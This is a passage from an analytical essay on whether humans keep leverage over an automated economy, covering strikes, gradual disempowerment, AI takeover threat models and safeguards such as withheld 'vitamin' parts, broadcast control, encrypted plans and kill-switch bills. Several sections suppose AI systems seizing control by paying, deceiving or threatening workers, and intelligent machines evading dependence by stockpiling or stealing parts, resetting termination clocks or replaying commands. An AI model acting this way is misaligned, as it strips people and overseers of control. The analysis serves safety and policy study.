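Haff's critics think he underestimates human agency. Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The Technosphere in Earth system analysis*, regard his view as extreme and propose studying technology, society and the environment as systems that shape one another. Haff replies that a detached, physical view shows which human goals are achievable. It may well show that, but it doesn't show who chooses among those goals.

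Part of the trouble is the word "autonomous". Haff's evidence shows that nobody is in charge of the technosphere as a whole. Nobody is in charge of the English language either, but a publisher can still change its spelling rules. Institutions have redirected technology many times. *Forms of Agency in the Earth System* treats the worldwide cuts in CFCs as a form of collective agency, though it adds that humanity has so far been better at causing global changes than at reversing them. Germany closed its last three nuclear plants in 2023, almost 23 years after its government and the power companies first agreed to phase them out. (It still has the waste, as Winner would have expected.)

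Describing the grid as if it defended itself also hides who makes the decisions. During the Texas storm of 2021, the grid operator ordered power cuts and local utilities chose which neighbourhoods went dark. Years earlier, the state had chosen not to make power plants prepare for severe cold. People will find it harder to hold anyone responsible for these choices if they think of the blackout as something the grid did.

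Hecht and Edwards, in *Fighting the Technosphere, and other Anthropocenic Angsts*, report that one of them finds the term "technosphere" inspiring and the other finds it regressive. *Gaian Systems* accuses Haff of championing the technosphere's interests and argues that a humane technosphere is at least conceivable. technosphere.blog's *Why we can regain agency and how* (2019) warns that scientists who are defeatist about technology may add to the loss of agency. The blog is inconsistent on this, since its *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) calls the impression of human control a "pre-scientific delusion".

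Szerszynski (2019), in *From tools to technosphere*, offers some evidence for Haff's side. He accepts that no single machine makes itself, but thinks the technosphere as a whole may do so, and notes that the world's energy use has stayed close to an exponential curve for at least 150 years. But billions of people who wanted more heat, light and travel could also have produced that curve, so it is weak evidence about whether they could have chosen differently.

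The critics seem to be right that people can redirect technology, but their examples also show that it happens slowly. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty that restricted them. A machine economy that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold in that time.

### What human labour buys

People who do a system's work can strike, withhold supplies, refuse an order or switch something off. They have this power even if no law grants it, and it shrinks as machines take over the work.

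How much a general strike would hurt production depends on which of Cotra's milestones AI has reached. Before AI reaches adequacy, the ability to produce something without people, a strike would stop production completely. A strike would no longer reduce production once AI reaches supremacy, when it produces more alone than with people's help.

A partial strike gets harder too. Suppose that M people are able to do the work and the system needs N of them. It stops only if fewer than N are willing to work, so the share who must refuse is more than

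1 − N ÷ M

If 50 million people have the right skills, the required share changes as follows:

| People the system needs | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 40 per cent |
| 5 million | 90 per cent |
| 500,000 | 99 per cent |
| 5,000 | 99.99 per cent |

Unions have sometimes persuaded 40 per cent of a workforce to strike, but nobody could expect 99.99 per cent of 50 million people to refuse well-paid work. Paying workers well also becomes much cheaper when only 5,000 are needed. Paying 30 million people $50,000 each costs $1.5 trillion a year, while paying 5,000 people $10 million each costs $50 billion.

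Rare skills are an exception. If only 6,000 people can do a job and the system needs 5,000 of them, a strike by a little over a sixth of them is enough to disrupt it. The last few specialists in a chip factory might therefore have more power than the millions of workers before them, though perhaps not for long. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers ran a reduced flight schedule until replacements had trained.

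One person can be enough to switch off a machine, so the ability to do it depends less on how many people there are than on whether they have access. But staff have access because they work at the site. If a power station had no staff, anyone who wanted to shut it down would first have to get in.

With software alone, people would keep much of this leverage because they would still do the physical work. *Embodied AI* (2025) points out that human strength and energy limit many tasks necessary for survival, such as growing food and building shelter. Robots that did these tasks would make employers less dependent on workers and less responsive to their needs, and would concentrate power among the robots' owners.

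### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human work, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI replaced that work, the second influence would disappear and the first would probably weaken with it, even if no AI plotted against anyone.

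For over a century, about 60 per cent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. People can buy what they want largely because they earn wages. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets faster AI systems make them, so even managers who dislike handing over decisions have a reason to do it. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace soon, which could speed up the change.

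Governments depend on people to pay taxes and serve in the security forces. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as elite Soviet troops did in August 1991 when they would not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. Automated forces would not refuse in this way, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay comfortable but lose influence. Suppose people's spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the economy doubles every 1.2 years. After ten years people can buy 22 per cent more, but their spending is about 0.3 per cent of the total. In the absolute version, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

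Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, for governments to tax AI and share out the money, could merely move the problem. People would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer rely on taxing them.

They compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent heavily on public services and jobs for their citizens while giving them little say in government, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it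 found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a state has when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. Oil states still need human soldiers and workers, but a fully automated state would not, so the comparison may understate the danger.

People could lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams mostly passed on the AI's judgements, and the teams outperformed everyone else, an increasing amount of important work would reflect values that those people might not share, even while employment figures looked normal.

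In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account all make matters worse, whereas people have historically usually noticed big changes and fought over them. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank then fails even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that expecting very powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden social upheaval before the AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

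This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default, particularly in the early stages, when strikes still hurt employers. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract they later won restricts it. But strikes also give employers a reason to automate sooner. And if workers in one country succeeded, firms in other countries could still automate and take business from that country's firms. Opposition would have to succeed in many places at about the same time, while people still had enough leverage.

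### Takeover and extinction

Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while they still depended on people for important physical work. They might get people to do that work by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

Small groups have often ruled large populations whose labour they needed. In the early twentieth century, little more than 1,000 senior civil servants, most of them British, governed about 300 million people in India. Gandhi argued in 1909 that the British held India only because Indians cooperated with them. He was largely right, but British rule lasted until 1947. Workers can use their leverage only if enough of them refuse together, and a ruler who can watch and punish them individually makes that very difficult. An AI might be better at watching and punishing individuals than any colonial government was.

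Cotra points out that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves as well. They could start without a complete supply chain, but they would have to be able to complete one before the existing chips, power stations and robots wore out.

An AI's dependence on human workers would give people only limited protection. An AI that needed 200,000 workers would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the people who fed them and treated their illnesses, but not the other 8 billion. Even this protection assumes that the AI wants to survive and judges its own needs correctly. An AI that didn't care about its survival, or wrongly believed it could manage without people, might kill everyone anyway. An accident might also kill everyone, as might a person using AI to make a pathogen.

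The two dangers therefore have different warning signs. Before AI could deliberately wipe out humanity, machines would probably have to take over the remaining human jobs in mining, power, chipmaking and repair. Cotra suggests that a current model attempting a takeover would try to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for that. Much of this activity involves large buildings and heavy equipment, so it would be hard to hide completely. However, companies have commercial reasons to build the same things, and an automated chip factory looks much the same whatever its AI is planning. Secret construction, or an AI taking control of equipment without authorisation, would be much more worrying than automation alone.

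A takeover that left people at work might involve no new factories. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. People could use these figures to detect a shift in power while the number of human workers was still high. The figures would not show whether people could overrule the AI systems, so somebody would also have to check whether the systems stop when people tell them to.

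Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do most tasks and people would still do a few, but it would be unclear whether those people could be replaced. She says we should not wait until self-sufficiency is obvious before putting safeguards in place. Once machines were self-sufficient, selection might also favour those that devoted fewer resources to people's needs, as Landry and Ellen argue. People would then no longer be able to respond by withholding their work.

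## Keeping machines dependent on people

People might keep this leverage by building machines that always need something only people can supply. Australia's rabbits would have done far less damage if they could eat only feed that farmers made.

An off switch differs from dependence on people because it works only if somebody notices the trouble and gets a signal through. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep stripping the land of minerals after a war because the survivors can't get a message to the factories. If the factories had needed a monthly delivery from people, they would have stopped once the deliveries ended, without any message.

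### Withheld parts and materials

Chirikjian suggests sending computers and lasers to a space factory mainly because they are hard to make there, but he adds that making the factory depend on these shipments is also safer. Machines that need such vitamin parts can't keep multiplying once people stop sending the parts.

Suppose factories could double in number every year, but each new one needs a control unit, and people deliver these only as needed, up to 100 a year. A single factory would become 128 after seven years. From then on the number would rise by only 100 a year, reaching about 1,400 20 years after the start instead of more than a million. If a twentieth of the factories wore out each year, there would never be more than 2,000.

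Stopping the deliveries would end growth at once, but half the existing factories would still be running about 14 years later. Withholding something the machines use up, such as fuel, would stop them sooner. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, has recommended making replicators depend on a fuel or "vitamins" that don't exist in nature.

Experiments with bacteria suggest that such dependence can be very reliable. In 2015 George Church's group at Harvard redesigned *E. coli* so that several essential proteins needed an artificial amino acid. When the researchers put about a trillion of the cells on food without it, they found no survivors. Dependence can also deepen by itself, as it did when the virus RNA in Spiegelman's test tube lost its instructions for an enzyme that he supplied. Freitas and Merkle explain that losing a function is far easier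 than evolving one.

Unlike bacteria, which can get around a shortage only by chance, an intelligent system can look for a way to do so. Before the First World War, German farms and explosives factories relied on nitrates from Chile. Britain's navy cut off the supply in 1914, and within about a year German plants were making nitrates from air in large quantities. Machines that depend on people for a part might also stockpile it, steal it or find another supplier. The best part to withhold is therefore one that is very hard to make, such as an advanced chip. People would have to keep making it for as long as they wanted the machines to work.

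### Instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of itself. In the "broadcast architecture", which Ralph Merkle developed for molecular machines, one large computer instead keeps the plans and sends simple commands to many small constructors. Freitas and Merkle recount that by 1992 Merkle was calling the constructors "gutless wonders" that could barely follow an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". The constructors build more constructors or something else, depending on the commands they receive, and they stop when the commands stop.

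Freitas and Merkle compare a broadcast system to a cell, whose nucleus sends RNA messages to as many as ten million ribosomes. A dividing cell copies its nucleus along with its ribosomes, so the cell as a whole needs no instructions from outside. The safeguard would fail if a broadcast system's constructors could likewise build and program another central computer, because the system would then be equally independent.

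Exponential assembly, a proposed scheme in which tiny robotic arms would build more arms, combines both safeguards. Freitas and Merkle note that the arms would need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside.

Central control is less robust and adaptable than local control, according to Freitas and Merkle, though they prefer it for safety. A robot on Mars that asked Earth for help would wait between 6 and 44 minutes, so its designers would want to let it make more decisions itself. Each such change would weaken the safeguard. Constructors with enough memory could also record the commands and replay them.

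A bigger problem is that broadcasting is a much better safeguard against mindless replicators than against intelligent ones. The constructors depend on the central computer, but that computer depends on people only if people control it. If an AI in a data centre directed a fleet of robots and stopped following its owners' orders, the robots would still obey the AI.

### Designs that stop working when altered

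Some replicators would have to carry their own plans. The Foresight Institute's rule is to encrypt these plans so that any copying error turns them into nonsense. With a suitable cipher, changing one stored bit scrambles the entire plan when the machine decrypts it. A mutant then can't build a slightly different machine, so the machines can't evolve by natural selection. A hash can detect the same errors, but a machine with a broken checker might ignore the warning and build from the altered plan. Encryption doesn't depend on a checker, because no machine can build anything from a scrambled plan.

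Encryption protects only the stored plan. It does nothing about worn sensors, an AI that learns, or a harmful redesign by someone with the key. It also slows useful changes, since each one has to go through the keyholder.

The institute also suggests routing control signals through the whole device, so that a detached part can't work alone, and giving machines a termination date. A machine that could reset its own clock would avoid the shutdown, and people can forget about the date until it causes an outage. In December 2018, an expired software certificate in Ericsson's network equipment cut off mobile data for about 30 million British customers for most of a day.

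### The Foresight guidelines

These design rules come from guidelines that the Foresight Institute began drafting at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The June 2000 version states that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It discourages evolution but does not prohibit it. It also recommends that developers keep records of what their replicators do and share the technology only with people who accept the guidelines.

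In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the equipment to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. Like Drexler and Phoenix, he argues that manufacturers don't need such a device, so they would lose little by leaving out either the equipment or the instructions. He also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls.

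The guidelines are voluntary. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, who had helped write them. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be a little too cautious. Nobody has yet built the kind of replicator the guidelines cover, so it is not known whether developers would follow them.

Their model was the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA. Jacobstein reports that privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review although they didn't have to. That is encouraging, but a review is a much smaller burden for a laboratory than giving up full automation would be for a manufacturer.

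Others wanted legal bans. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) names the computer scientist Bill Joy, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama as supporters of a moratorium on the technology. Freitas and Merkle favour banning only the dangerous designs, much as governments let anyone buy a highway flare but restrict plastic explosives to specialists.

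The Foresight Institute objects that a general ban, even if 99.99 per cent effective, would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. This is a serious problem for microscopic replicators, because a single release could be enough. It matters much less for robots and factories, since a ten-thousandth of the world's industry would take years to grow large and would be hard to hide.

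### People in the AI supply chain

AI depends on people at many points, but withdrawing their work would have very different effects.

| Work that people keep | How soon AI would stop without it | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the power supply | Hours to days | Everyone on the same grid |
| Making and repairing robots | Months to years | Buyers of the goods that robots make |
| Making advanced chips | Years, as old chips fail | Other computer users, gradually |

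Cutting off electricity is the fastest method, but it would also harm people the most. The harm would be smaller if staff could disconnect each data centre without cutting power to homes and hospitals. Withholding chips would hurt fewer people, but it would be far too slow in an emergency.

Governments could require human staff by law. American regulations, for example, have long required a licensed operator at the controls of every working nuclear reactor. Keeping somebody on duty day and night at 50,000 industrial sites would take about 200,000 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $20 billion a year, which is very little in a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

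However, a legal requirement doesn't make the machines dependent. If the operators walked out and robots could do their jobs, production could continue illegally. To keep machines dependent, people would have to leave some essential work that machines can't do, for instance by not building robots that can repair chipmaking equipment. That would cost much more, because somebody would have to give up a very profitable product.

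Cotra wants a count of how many people AI still needs. A public count would show whether such gaps were closing. It should list experts separately from people who only follow an AI's directions, because experts are much harder to replace.

Regulators could measure how much a power station, chip plant or robot factory depends on people by testing how long it could run while its staff waited outside. FANUC's reported 30 days without workers is a figure of this kind. Employment statistics would not be enough, because they show how many people work at a site but not how many it needs. The tests would probably have to be mandatory, since companies might otherwise publish only the results that impressed their customers.

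### What recent bills would reach

Four bills that members of the US Congress introduced or announced in 2025 and 2026 address parts of the problem, but none is mainly about keeping people involved in production. The US government's refusal to fund the creation of mirror organisms is closer than these bills to a rule against self-replicating artefacts.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill lists a "loss-of-control scenario" among the incidents it covers. It would also require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an analysis of AI systems' "self-replication capabilities". That phrase appears in a list of behaviours seen in testing, so it probably refers to software that copies itself. The analysis might give early warning of such copying,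 but it would not restrict automated factories.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require AI developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that refused could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says a shutdown could be triggered by a loss of control, or by unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill could therefore stop an AI that was running factories if its developer still controlled the computers, but it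 would be little help against a stolen copy.

The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes a ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek international agreements to prevent such AI elsewhere. The ban would probably cover any single AI able to direct a whole machine economy, but it might not cover a collection of narrower systems that each ran one industry. The summary does not mention robots or factories.

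The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Existing data centres could keep running, and companies could still automate chip plants, mines and robot factories.

### Competitors who leave people out

The main objection to all these safeguards is that people who adopt them will lose to people who don't. Binder argues that if one American state restricted robots, companies would build their factories in a neighboring state. If the whole country gave robots up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from developing the technology, and with so much profit available, he writes, "someone would say yes." If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years late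 has only a quarter of its rival's production.

Economic models help explain why the temptation to automate the last human jobs would be strong. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines have not taken over, limit how much growth automation can bring. Automating the last few human jobs could therefore be worth much more than automating the first few.

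Binder's own figures suggest that keeping some jobs for people need not slow growth at first. He thinks an economy could grow twentyfold with one task in 20 left to people, which is more than four doublings. A country that reserved that share of tasks might therefore keep pace with its rivals for several years, if workers could easily move into the reserved jobs. If it reserved one task in 1,000, its economy could double about ten times. But the whole world would then need fewer than 4 million workers to produce what it does today, so people would have much less leverage.

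A historical version of the objection is less convincing. Freitas and Merkle quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who says that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that as a result German missiles later hit London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. But the missiles came almost 70 years after the ban, from a huge military programme, and the British government was free to start one too.

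Competition also matters less while a few firms and countries control the hardest steps. A rival that wants to automate everything still needs advanced chips, which for now means dealing with TSMC and ASML or spending years replacing them. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. This kind of control delays rivals but also gives them a reason to end their dependence, and Chinese companies have responded by trying to develop their own machines.

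International agreements on dangerous technologies have had mixed results. Jacobstein says that controls on nuclear weapons have worked in part, helped by the scarcity of raw materials, while countries violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale almost from the start. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Like a nuclear programme, a robot economy would need large sites and rare equipment that inspectors could find. But it would be harder to restrain because robots, unlike bombs, make their owners rich.

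Companies may also leave their systems incomplete to save money. In the designs for a lunar factory, most of the digging was for the last tenth of the material, and importing that tenth looked cheaper. This is a strong reason to expect space factories to depend on Earth for a long time. It is a weaker reason to expect factories on Earth to depend on people, because a robot factory that buys its bearings may be buying them from another automated factory. The two together might need no people even if neither could operate alone, so anyone checking for dependence would also have to trace the suppliers' suppliers.
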